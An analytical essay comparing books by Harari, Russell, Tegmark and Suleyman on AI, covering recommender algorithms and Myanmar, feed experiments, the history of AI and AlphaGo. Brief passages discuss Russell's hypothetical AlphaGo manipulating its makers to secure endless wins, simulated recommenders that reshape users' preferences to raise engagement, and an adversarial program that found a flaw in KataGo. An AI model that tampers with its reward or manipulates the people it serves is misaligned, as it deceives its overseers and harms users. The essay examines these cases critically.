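Harari's clearest proposal is to ban software that poses as a person. He compares such software to counterfeit money, an analogy he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. States punish forgers because money stops working if people can't trust it, and public debate could fail in the same way if citizens couldn't tell whether they were arguing with people or software. Harari would still welcome AI doctors and tutors that identify themselves as AI. A narrow California law of this kind, in force since 2019, forbids using a disguised bot to sell something or influence a vote.

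Such a ban would not make AI less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-written weakens its effect. The ban would do more to limit the number of fake people, because it would stop one operator from posing as ten thousand concerned citizens. But it would mostly bind companies that obey the law, and a foreign intelligence service would ignore it.

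He would also hold social media companies responsible for what their algorithms promote, though not for everything users write, and stop algorithms from running important public debates unsupervised. He offers several principles for surveillance. Anyone who collects information about a person should use it to help that person, as a doctor must. No one should store all of it in one place, so police files should stay separate from health records. Citizens must be able to watch the governments and companies that watch them. A system that scores people should leave them room to change.

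Harari thinks nobody can write rules in advance for unforeseen dangers, so he wants permanent institutions whose staff understand algorithms, use computers to check them and explain their findings to the public. METR's study of Anthropic's internal data is a small example of this work, and its redactions show how much such bodies depend on the companies they examine. Harari would also train machines to express doubt about their own judgements, which is close to Russell's plan for a machine that is unsure what people want. He suggests that rival powers could still agree on rules, as countries that compete fiercely at football do.

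### What the reviewers objected to

Most reviewers enjoyed the book. The paperback quotes Steven Poole in the Guardian, who called Harari "a superb narrative writer", and Dennis Duncan in the New York Times, who called the book "a useful, well-informed primer". Konch called the analysis "sweeping". Reviewers' serious objections were to Harari's history and his forecast.

*The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, is the harshest on the book's history. Harari links the fall of the Roman Republic to information networks too poor to support democracy on such a scale. The reviewer complains that Harari leaves out more common explanations, such as failed land reform and politicians who kept raising the stakes. The reviewer adds that Rome's networks were in some ways too good, because Julius Caesar used them to send home his accounts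 of the war in Gaul, which kept him popular and helped him become dictator.

The example counts against Harari's version of Roman history but fits his general theory well. Caesar's reports connected thousands of Romans to one ambitious general, whether or not the reports were accurate. The reviewer also concedes that mass democracy may have been impossible across the whole empire, as Harari argues.

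The same reviewer makes a better point about science. If its defining feature were institutions that reward scepticism and new ideas, moral philosophy departments would make as much progress as biology departments, and they don't. Harari underrates experiment, which settles the disagreements that scepticism raises. This matters for his remedies as well as his history, because an institution that inspects algorithms will correct its errors reliably only if it can test its conclusions.

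In the Australian Book Review, Robyn Arianrhod notes that Harari writes about ancient Mesopotamia's records as the beginnings of bureaucracy but says little about mathematics, which she thinks affects how he describes AI. He calls AI alien, but in her view mathematics has long taken people beyond everyday imagination and could have helped him make the machines easier to understand. She accepts that popular history has to simplify. Her point makes AI seem less strange, but it doesn't make an algorithm's decision easier for a defendant to challenge.

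The objections to Harari's forecast are stronger. Reason's reviewer accuses him of slanting his argument by portraying AI as always brilliant and people as always helpless. Harari takes the spread of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, as a sign that nearly everyone will fall for ideologies written by machines, but the reviewer replies that QAnon appealed mainly to people who already liked conspiracy theories. Harari also tends to assume that a bad trend will continue and that nobody will do anything about it. The eight-week experiment supports much of this criticism, since people whose chatbot secretly tried to influence them hardly changed their views. But the one-conversation result shows that people who do listen to a machine can change their minds a good deal, so the criticism should not be taken too far.

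In the Spectator, James Ball highlighted the boldest part of the forecast, that AI might come to dominate humanity simply by telling a better story than people do. The experiments found nothing close to that. The largest average shifts, about 13 and 21 points, each came from an open argument about a single policy. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, most of the change had faded within ten months.

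Killian Fox, in the Observer, called the book a diagnosis and a call to action but noted some "curious blind spots", including how little Harari says about capitalism. This objection bears on the book's central argument. When a bank's program refuses someone a loan, the bank's owners keep the profit and can replace the program, so for now most of the power that Harari attributes to machines belongs to the companies that run them. He does discuss lobbying by technology companies and how to tax firms that collect data instead of money. But if owners are still in charge, laws on competition and ownership matter at least as much as rules about bots.

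Daniel Immerwahr, a historian who reviewed the book for the *Atlantic*, asked whether such an alarming vision would help anyone avoid the dangers. A review in *Reason* called Harari's proposals "strangely muted" after hundreds of pages of warning. Harari is most precise about software that pretends to be human, though the evidence for mass manipulation is still thin. He is much vaguer about decisions that nobody can explain, although courts had accepted one in the case of Eric Loomis eight years before *Nexus* came out.

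## Social media algorithms as evidence in Human Compatible and Nexus

Most of the dangerous machines in these books don't exist yet, but recommender algorithms, which choose what users see next on social networks and video sites, already serve billions of people. Stuart Russell and Yuval Noah Harari both use them as their main example of a machine doing large-scale harm by pursuing a simple objective. If the example holds, goal misalignment has already happened, and the case for it doesn't depend on hypothetical machines told to fetch coffee or de-acidify the oceans.

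In the first chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that social media algorithms are typically designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what they show. He thinks that instead of just learning what each person likes, they learn "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." It is easier to show predictable users things they will click on, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Russell blames this process for a revival of fascism and thinks it could break up NATO and the EU. He calls that "not bad for a few lines of code", though he allows that some humans helped.

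He claims that the programs made people's politics more extreme, and that they did so because they had learned that changing people improved their results. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

Harari needs only something like the first. In *Nexus*, companies tell their software to maximise engagement (clicks, comments, shares and time spent), and the software finds by trial and error that outrage increases it. His most serious example is Myanmar, where the army killed and expelled the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2016 and 2017. Facebook (2018) accepted that it had not been "doing enough" to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Harari replies that Facebook was admitting only a failure to remove what users wrote and ignoring what its own algorithms did, in a passage reprinted in Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim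 Hate in Myanmar*. He contrasts Wirathu, a monk who preached hatred of Muslims, with the abbot Vithuddha, who sheltered more than eight hundred of them and told a mob it would have to kill him first. Harari calls the algorithms "the kingmakers" because they determined which of such men got attention.

### Why a program might gain by changing its users

Suppose, using invented figures, that a site shows someone 100 items, one after another. He clicks on 30 per cent of moderate items. He clicks on only 20 per cent of the first ten extreme items, but then acquires a taste for them and clicks on half of the rest. The site would get about 47 clicks by showing him only extreme items and 30 by showing him only moderate ones, so a site that maximizes clicks has an incentive to change his taste.

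| | Clicks if every item is moderate | Clicks if every item is extreme |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 items | 3 | 2 |
| Next 90 items | 27 | 45 |
| Total | 30 | 47 |

A program that maximises only the chance of the next click shows a moderate item, because that chance is 30 per cent, against 20 for the alternative. It makes the same choice every time, so the user never changes. A program that plans over all 100 items gives up one click early on and gains eighteen later. Any program that plans more than 15 items ahead gets more clicks this way. It needs no concept of politics, only the information that this sequence earns more clicks.

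Russell's description is therefore a problem for his argument, which requires a program that plans ahead. Taken literally, the description is of a program that maximises the probability of a click on the item in front of the user, and such a program has no incentive to change the user.

The next-click program can still change people by accident. If the user had clicked on extreme items 35 per cent of the time from the start, the program would have shown them immediately, and his taste would have shifted as a side effect. In both cases, an observer would see a moderate user who gets extreme items and becomes extreme. But only the planner would keep showing him items he doesn't want in order to make him want them.

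Companies also test new versions of their software on samples of users, often for weeks, and keep the versions that raise activity. If one version changed people so that they came back more often, a company might adopt it without anyone intending to change them. Russell's mechanism is therefore possible even if the program itself doesn't plan ahead. But the effect would have to be large enough to show up in the test, and a company can usually gain more by getting better at guessing what people already like.

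Russell later co-wrote a study of the planning version, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). It simulated 1,000 users who started with similar tastes and drifted towards tastes they expected the site to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable than others. They then compared a program that maximised immediate engagement with one that planned ahead. Both changed users' tastes, but the planner changed them much more and gathered users in one region of taste. The planner scored 7.49 for engagement and the short-sighted program 5.71. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by users' original tastes, the short-sighted program got 1.99 and the planner −0.08, so by those tastes the planner's recommendations were worth nothing.

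The researchers also trained a planner that was rewarded for serving users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed if the site had shown items at random. Its engagement fell to 5.28, but its score by the original tastes rose to 6.21. Companies could in principle reduce the danger this way, but they would lose about 30 per cent of the planner's engagement.

Carroll and colleagues say that they chose the set-up so that a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. They add that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell, a co-author of the paper, had written three years earlier as if the manipulation were an established fact. The paper describes recommenders as traditionally short-sighted and planning as a growing trend, with YouTube and Meta, Facebook's owner, among the leaders. So Russell's mechanism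 may fit future feeds better than those of 2016.

### What experiments on feeds have found

There is good evidence that ranking by engagement promotes some hostile content. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm showed about 800 users in early 2023 with what a chronological feed would have shown them. They report that the algorithm favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users said the political posts it picked made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer those posts to the ones in the chronological feed. This is a clear but modest example of a program achieving its objective without giving people what they want.

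It is harder to show that feeds change people's politics. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, ran the largest test during the 2020 American election and published it in *Science* in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They recruited more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram and switched a random group to a chronological feed for three months. That group spent much less time on the sites. They saw less abusive language on Facebook, but on both sites they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political views and dislike of the other party did not change significantly.

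In the same project, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues left the algorithm on but cut the content Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. That made no measurable difference to their attitudes either.

These results count against the simplest version of Russell's story, in which the feed keeps pushing people towards extremes and they would drift back without it. But years of use may already have changed people, and three months without the algorithm might not undo that. Everyone else was still using the ordinary feed, so the experiments couldn't detect an effect on politicians or newspapers that compete for attention there. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the experiments hadn't compared the plain feed with the usual algorithm.

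An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that turning a feed algorithm on and turning it off have different effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic feed or a plain one for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the plain feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. People who moved the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Neither switch significantly affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the opposing party.

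This is the closest match to Russell's claim found so far in a working system, because the software had a lasting effect on what people chose to see. But it doesn't show that the program promoted activists to shape later behaviour. A program optimising for immediate reactions would also have promoted activists if their posts got those reactions.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) directly changed what people saw in their feeds. For ten days, 1,256 people on X let a language model identify posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic rules, and move them up or down as they scrolled. Those who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. The shift was about two points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers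 compare to roughly three years of change in the United States. People who saw more of these posts also immediately became sadder and angrier. The experiment shows that a feed can change feelings, but it doesn't show the effect of X's own ranking, because the researchers themselves varied exposure to the posts. Ten days is also too short to tell whether the change lasts.

YouTube has the worst reputation for leading viewers to extremes, but studies only partly support it. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) set up 100,000 automated accounts, trained them on videos of different political leanings and followed the recommendations. The share of videos from conspiracy and extremist channels grew as they did so, most of all for accounts trained on very right-wing videos, but it stayed small. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked what 1,181 Americans watched in 2020. Most viewing of extremist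 channels came from people who already held strong racial and gender resentments. They usually arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended such channels to people who didn't subscribe to them.

An automated account can accept every recommendation, which few people do, so the second study is better evidence of what happened to viewers. However, both studies came after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce this sort of content. Scott Alexander raised the same caveat when he doubted Russell's evidence in Slate Star Codex. Studies of the newer algorithm can't show that the one Russell wrote about was harmless, and nobody outside the company can now run the old one.

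### What is known about Myanmar

Facebook carried a great deal of hatred against the Rohingya, and it reached a great many people in Myanmar. In *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024), Schissler recounts that the price of a SIM card there fell from nearly $1,000 to just over $1 by early 2014. Within a year almost 60 per cent of people owned a phone, and the great majority of those who went online used only Facebook.

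The United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar, which reported in September 2018, called the role of social media "significant". It found that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate and that the company's response had been "slow and ineffective". Many accounts use a stronger phrase, that Facebook played a "determining role". The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, said this to reporters six months earlier, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). In its report, the mission said that investigators still had to examine how far posts had led to real violence, and regretted that Facebook could provide no figures for the country.

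Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, to assess its impact in Myanmar, though BSR kept editorial control. For the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice and consulted about 60 people. They concluded that people had linked posts to offline violence, but that nobody fully understood the relationship. They also warned that Facebook's link to the abuses "should not be overestimated", because attention to the company could help the government and army escape responsibility. BSR advised Facebook to research how hate speech spread through its network in Myanmar. Harari's claim needs that research, which was still only a recommendation in 2018.

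Neither inquiry tested the ranking algorithm. The best evidence on it comes from Amnesty International (2022), which analysed internal Facebook documents made public by the former employee Frances Haugen. In 2019 one employee cited "compelling evidence" that features such as recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant reason why hate speech flourished. Another explained that the system treated comments as a sign of interest, so a comment from someone who hated a post could help spread it. The same employee mentioned experiments in which Facebook's measures of misinformation and hate improved after it removed the part of the system that predicted what people would share.

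This evidence comes from inside the company and some of it is experimental, so it supports Harari's general point well. But the employees wrote two years after the killings and about the platform as a whole. One of them asked what happens when a company introduces viral content to places where people already believe the worst about vulnerable ethnic groups, and answered, "The honest answer is we don't know."

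Myanmar's military also worked hard to spread the hatred. Amnesty International cites a New York Times investigation which found that hundreds of soldiers ran fake accounts and celebrity pages and timed their posts for peak viewing hours. By the end of 2017, the commander-in-chief's own page had more than 1.3 million followers. In mid-2014, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country. With that audience and almost nobody to remove its posts, the army could have reached most of Myanmar even through a chronological feed.

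The hatred did not begin with Facebook either. New America's *How Much Is Facebook Really to Blame for Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar?* argues that Facebook's usual fault is bringing fringe views into the mainstream, but that in Myanmar the mainstream was already deeply racist. Harari's own example supports this, since Vithuddha faced the mob in the town of Meiktila in 2013, before cheap SIM cards had brought most of the country online.

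Research on Rwanda offers an example of stronger evidence. Amnesty International cites a study in which the economist David Yanagizawa compared villages that could receive a radio station inciting the 1994 genocide with villages that could not. Killings were 65 to 77 per cent higher where the signal reached. This makes it believable that propaganda on Facebook also cost lives, but it doesn't support Harari's argument about machines, because human broadcasters chose every word on that station. To get similar evidence for Myanmar, researchers would need to compare places or periods with different rankings, and only Facebook has the data. For that reason, TIME called the company's effect on the violence impossible to quantify.

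Schissler warns that Myanmar has become a template for explaining other cases, including dangers from AI, and that the template is narrow because most analyses look only at content that vilifies the victims. He had himself warned in 2014, three years before the worst of the killing, that "invisible algorithms" could help to justify mass violence there. His objection applies to *Nexus*, which attributes a good deal of the atrocity to Facebook's ranking, although an army planned and carried it out. The evidence supports a smaller claim, that the ranking probably helped hatred spread further than it otherwise would have, though nobody knows how much further.

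### How much of the comparison with advanced AI survives

Russell describes what a few lines of code had done, then asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. The comparison holds up where it concerns objectives. Facebook wanted to know what people valued but measured what they reacted to, and the difference became clear when a program was good at producing reactions. The company stopped maximising clicks, as LeCun told Russell, but in 2019 its employees described a similar flaw in how it counted comments.

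The comparison fails on the off switch, because Facebook's program never hid its effects or resisted a change, and engineers had the technical means to alter it at any time. According to one document that Amnesty International quotes, staff could tell fairly well when a change to the ranking would increase hate speech, but often couldn't launch a remedy because of "policy concerns". People blocked the remedies, and some of them had a financial reason to. Russell's coffee robot example leaves out the danger that a machine has no need to protect itself while its owners are making money from it.

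Russell's argument depends less on the social media example than Harari's does. Russell's case against fixed objectives rests on reasoning about capable machines, and the small effect of feeds on people's politics reveals little about a system that could plan for months. If anything, the simulations suggest that the risk grows as recommenders learn to plan. Harari presents Myanmar as the first time that decisions by a non-human intelligence helped to bring about an atrocity, so his claim depends on the ranking having made a real difference there. Facebook could have helped to settle the question in 2018 by giving the United Nations mission the figures it wanted for Myanmar.

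## How the four books tell the history of AI

In Nexus, Harari presents the killings in Myanmar as a historic first. They count as one in a history of information networks, but in a history of computing, Facebook's ranking algorithm is only one more program with a badly chosen objective. Each of the four books places AI in a different history, and each history makes some parts of the future look settled and others open to choice.

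### Four different pasts

Tegmark goes back furthest. The first chapter of Life 3.0 puts "A Brief History of Complexity" before his three stages of life, so AI arrives after nearly fourteen billion years in which matter has organised itself in ever more complicated ways. On that scale superintelligence looks like the next stage, and the numbering adds to this impression because people expect version 3.0 of anything to replace version 2.0. But most living things are still at Tegmark's first stage after four billion years, and nothing in evolution requires a third. He leaves the outcome open, and four of his twelve futures contain no superintelligence, but a reader who has followed the story from the Big Bang may still feel that something went wrong in those four.

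Russell's history covers a single profession and the idea of intelligence it started with. Because he traces the danger to the standard model, the danger looks like a mistake that a few thousand people made and could correct together. He told the Future of Life Institute that the field's first phase should perhaps end. He gives much less attention to the companies and governments that now pay those people.

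Suleyman begins with flood stories, including those of the Hindu hero Manu, the Epic of Gilgamesh and Noah, then calls the spread of technology a "seemingly immutable law". Nobody decides where a wave goes, so the image makes this spread look unavoidable before he has offered any evidence that it is. Later he allows for choice, writing that the harm technology does isn't inherent but depends on how people govern it. The flood stories also fit only part of his subject. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, argued in *X-Risk* (2020) that people began to think seriously about human extinction only in modern times, because in older tales of destruction the gods had a purpose and the world began again. Manu survives his flood, and people would survive most of the catastrophes Suleyman fears, but not the extinction he occasionally mentions.

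Harari is the only historian of the four, and he says the least about the history of AI research. His history runs from Stone Age stories through the Bible to Stalin's bureaucracy. It leaves the most open to human choice, because the same printing presses served both Copernicus and Kramer, and the same radio sets served both democrats and dictators. But he treats it as settled that computers have joined the network and will make decisions in it. His answer, as quoted in the Australian Book Review, is to build institutions that "combine the powers of humans and computers", which assumes that the computers will stay.

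### Dartmouth, two collapses and deep learning

Russell tells the field's history in about three pages of his first chapter. He starts in 1956, when the mathematician John McCarthy and a few colleagues held the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. Early successes followed, including Alan Robinson's method for general logical reasoning and Samuel's draughts program. Interest first collapsed in the late 1960s, when early machine learning and machine translation fell short of what researchers had promised. A 1973 report to the British government found that no part of the field had yet had the promised major impact.

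Russell was eleven then and didn't know about the report. Two years later he tried to make a pocket calculator intelligent, although it could hold only thirty-six keystrokes. He then wrote a chess program for a supercomputer at Imperial College London, on a stack of punched cards two feet high. By the time he became a professor at Berkeley in the 1980s, companies were excited about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. These proved inadequate for many of the jobs people gave them, and interest collapsed again. His AI course had 25 students in 1990 and more than 900 by the time he wrote the book.

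Deep learning revived the field from about 2011, with rapid advances in speech recognition, image recognition and translation. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in 2017. Russell remarks that some experts had not expected this until 2097, if ever. The date seems to come from a 1997 New York Times article in which Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who enjoyed Go but had little expertise in AI, said that it might take a hundred years or longer. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, erred in the other direction when he predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty.

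Russell attributes both collapses to machines that weren't smart enough, which is true but incomplete. He says little about computing power or about money, although the American military paid for much of the early research. The main ideas behind deep learning were decades old by 2011, and they began to work well when researchers had chips designed for video games and millions of labelled photographs from the internet. Russell argues against a ban on the grounds that nobody can forbid equations on a whiteboard, but if progress depends as much on chips as on equations, governments can count and restrict the chips.

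In the Nautilus article *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord begins at Dartmouth and writes that many researchers gave up on general intelligence after early disappointments and turned to specific problems. Russell, by contrast, writes that the field's goal had always been human-level or superhuman AI. Ord's version explains better why so few researchers asked what success would bring, since most of them weren't trying to build general intelligence.

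### Four uses of one Go match

All four books use AlphaGo's victory, but they draw different lessons from it. *The Concept of 'Cat Face'* (Taylor, 2016) reported that tens of millions of people watched the match live. The program won four games to one. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a scoring rule that drew on experts' knowledge. The New Left Review explains that AlphaGo had no such rule. It first learned to imitate human games and then played against itself many times, adjusting its play to win more often.

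Most of the discussion concerns move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone where professionals thought no good player would. Tegmark takes the move as a sign that machines can have intuition and creativity. He expects similar programs to challenge or help human strategists in investment, politics and war.

Russell is more interested in what a cleverer AlphaGo might do than in the move itself. The program's world contains only a board and a score. He imagines a version that infers that somebody outside that world sets the score, then uses patterns of stones to communicate with its makers and persuade them to award it wins forever. He uses the example to illustrate his point about confusing a reward signal with the reward itself.

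According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, Suleyman, who was an eyewitness, stresses how hard Go is, with more possible positions than atoms in the known universe, and how the strange move confounded Lee. He later uses the matches to show that countries won't hold back. Ke Jie's defeat in the Chinese town of Wuzhen became known as China's "Sputnik moment", and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials had probably been working on a plan of that size for longer than two months, but Lee's defeat in Seoul a year earlier may have encouraged them.

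The Asia Business Daily's *Warning from the Father of AlphaGo* gives Suleyman too much credit. DeepMind's 2016 AlphaGo paper has twenty authors, led by David Silver and Aja Huang, and Suleyman isn't one of them.

Harari takes much of his account from Suleyman, so the two books aren't independent accounts of what happened in Seoul. He uses the move to show that AI is alien, because people had played Go for more than two thousand years without exploring that part of the game. He also uses it to show that nobody can fathom AI, since even DeepMind couldn't say why the program chose the move. According to the website I'd Rather Be Writing, members of a book club discussing *Nexus* debated whether AI is alien at all or only a reflection of human data.

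AlphaGo's estimate that a human player would choose that move about one time in ten thousand partly supports Harari. But Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo also rated at about one in ten thousand, so an improbable move isn't proof of a non-human mind. Harari's second claim goes too far. Nobody could find the reason for the move by inspecting the network, but professionals studied the move afterwards and learned from it. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, and found that players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, partly because they tried more new ideas.

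Superhuman programs also turned out to be beatable. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in 14 of 15 games. He used a trick that a research team, including Russell, had found by training another program to look for weaknesses. A beginner could have seen the danger that KataGo missed. This weakens the lesson Tegmark draws from games, that a machine much better than people will prevail, because a program can be far better on average and still lose to someone who knows where it fails.

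### Who first raised the danger

People had warned about intelligent machines long before any of these authors did.

| Year | Who | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler, novelist | Machines are evolving much faster than animals and will one day rule people |
| 1951 | Alan Turing, computing pioneer | Thinking machines would soon outstrip people, who should expect them to take control |
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener, mathematician | People who can't interfere with a machine must be sure it has the right purpose |
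| 1965 | Irving Good, mathematician | The first ultra-intelligent machine would be humanity's last necessary invention, if it were docile enough to explain how to control it |
| 2001 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI | The makers of a self-improving machine must make it friendly from the start |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | A superintelligence with almost any goal could be fatal to humanity |

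Russell gives the most credit to the early figures, including Butler, Turing and Wiener. Tegmark relies on Good, Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, several of whom he knew personally. Harari opens with Greek myth and Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice and takes the problem of misaligned goals mainly from Bostrom.

Suleyman gives himself the largest role. He writes that he made his argument many times over a decade "behind closed doors", and that in 2010 almost no one was talking seriously about AI. One of the few who were was his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, whose 2008 doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines ended with a discussion of their dangers. In 2010 Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute, and through that circle they met Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor. DeepMind therefore owed its early funding partly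 to people who already feared what it might build.

None of this explains why AI researchers paid so little attention to warnings from men as eminent as Turing and Wiener. Part of the reason is that the new field kept its distance from Wiener, who would soon give it one of its clearest warnings. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and McCarthy later wrote that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid being associated with it. He didn't want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

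### How the concern became a field

Tegmark ends *Life 3.0* with a firsthand account of the Future of Life Institute. According to SuperSummary, a visit to the Science Museum in London moved him deeply because he thought of machines replacing the people who had invented everything on display, and he resolved to concentrate on AI safety. The institute's first conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, aimed to move the discussion "from worrying to working", from arguing about how much to fear AI to doing research that could start immediately.

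The conference achieved much of this. An open letter on AI safety circulated there, and according to Wikipedia's article *Future of Life Institute*, Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI experts later signed it. Musk also gave the institute ten million dollars, much of which funded 37 research teams, including Russell's. The group photograph from Puerto Rico, printed in Tegmark's book, includes Russell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Suleyman. Tegmark, Russell and Suleyman were therefore at the same meeting before any of their three books on AI risk came out, and Suleyman was closer to this circle than *The Coming Wave* suggests.

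The institute's second meeting, in January 2017, took place at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. The participants adopted 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90 per cent of them supported. Mountain Beltway's *Life 3.0, by Max Tegmark*, an otherwise careful review, goes beyond the evidence in concluding that the two conferences achieved a kind of consensus in the AI community. The institute chose whom to invite, and the New York Times called the event a private gathering. LeCun attended, yet two years later he told Russell that they were arguing about the sex of angels. One of the principles begins by noting that there is no consensus on how capable AI might become.

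Tegmark's account is reliable about what his institute did, but it makes 2015 look more like a beginning than it was. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, had brought leading AI researchers to the same site at Asilomar in 2009 to discuss the long-term future of their field. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, though they recommended more research on keeping complex systems under human control. This is awkward for both sides of the debate about AI risk, because established researchers had considered the danger and most were not alarmed.

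Russell's account of himself is more modest. The question "What If We Do Succeed?" in his 1995 textbook came from David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young scholar asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and finds that they have never thought about it. Russell says that in 2010 the people who worried were still mostly outsiders, and he told the Future of Life Institute that the problem struck him in about 2013.

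The textbook suggests that Russell's change of mind was less sudden. The third edition, published about three years before 2013, lists the end of the human race among the possible results of success in AI and discusses Yudkowsky's proposals for a friendly machine. Students were therefore reading about the outsiders' idea in the field's standard textbook before its co-author fully accepted it. Physics Today dates his work on inverse reinforcement learning, the main tool of his remedy, even earlier, to 1998, when he was not thinking of using it to control a superintelligence.

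Scholars who have studied the field give more weight to organisation and money than Tegmark and Russell do. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues traced the field to overlapping communities interested in existential risk and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. These communities built the field through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers. One of their largest funders, Open Philanthropy, gave about $5.5 million to launch Russell's centre at Berkeley in 2016.

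This supports Leonardo Impett's remark in the New Left Review that the movement did not grow up naturally among worried engineers in machine-learning laboratories. He was right about its origins, but engineers inside the laboratories did a growing share of the work from June 2016. That month, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed practical problems such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase to finish sooner.

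Who paid for an idea doesn't settle whether it is true, but the funding history does affect how much to read into the field's growth. Slate Star Codex called Russell's *Human Compatible* proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. That was true, but by then donors had spent several years and many millions of dollars trying to bring it about. Insiders also tended to promote one another. When the institute Tegmark leads interviewed Russell, it introduced *Human Compatible* as a cornerstone of the subject, alongside *Superintelligence* and Tegmark's own *Life 3.0*.

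### What Rutherford got wrong

Tegmark and Russell both say that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day of Ernest Rutherford calling atomic power "moonshine". Historians of physics accept most of this account. Richard Rhodes opens *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) with Szilard stepping off a kerb in Southampton Row, London, on 12 September 1933. The evidence for this moment is Szilard's own recollection, recorded more than 25 years later, so the exact day is plausible but not certain.

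Rutherford's mistake was smaller than the story suggests. According to The Times's report of the speech, he was describing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms, which he called a poor and inefficient way to produce energy. He was right about that method. Szilard's idea needed neutrons, which can reach a nucleus more easily because they carry no electric charge. The historian John Jenkin argued in *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011) that Rutherford was also more open to the possibility in private than in public. He had told Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, that research on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence.

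The story also leaves out how long it took to get from Szilard's idea to a working reactor. In slides for a talk, Russell put Szilard's remark that the world was "headed for grief" beneath the date in 1933, but Szilard was describing an experiment of March 1939. He had searched without success in the years between for an element that would sustain the reaction. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty that he was giving up his secret patent, in the same week that two chemists in Berlin reported the results that led to the discovery of fission. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the walk.

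Rutherford was too pessimistic, but other nuclear physicists made the opposite mistake. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades. No fusion power station has yet supplied a home with electricity. A single striking case can't show how often experts are wrong about what is possible, because that would require counting failed predictions of both kinds.

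In 1933 Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction but knew of no material that would sustain one, and nobody could have said when such a material would be found. AI researchers in 2019 were in a similar position, so Russell's advice to prepare early was sensible whatever the odds.

### The bomb as a case of containment

Szilard was also the first to try to contain nuclear technology. Early in 1939 he asked fellow physicists to stop publishing their results on neutrons and uranium. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published that spring, and scientists in Germany soon alerted their government. The episode fits Suleyman's claim that a culture of open research keeps technology advancing.

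Events after 1945 fit it less well. Suleyman treats nuclear weapons as a rare and partial success of containment. According to Prometheus Root, a website that summarises *The Coming Wave*, he attributes this success to the rare materials and enormous sums the weapons require, and to the threat of mutual destruction. AI, according to the summary, has none of these limits. That is true of a model anyone can download, but too strong for training a new one, which takes scarce chips and billions of dollars.

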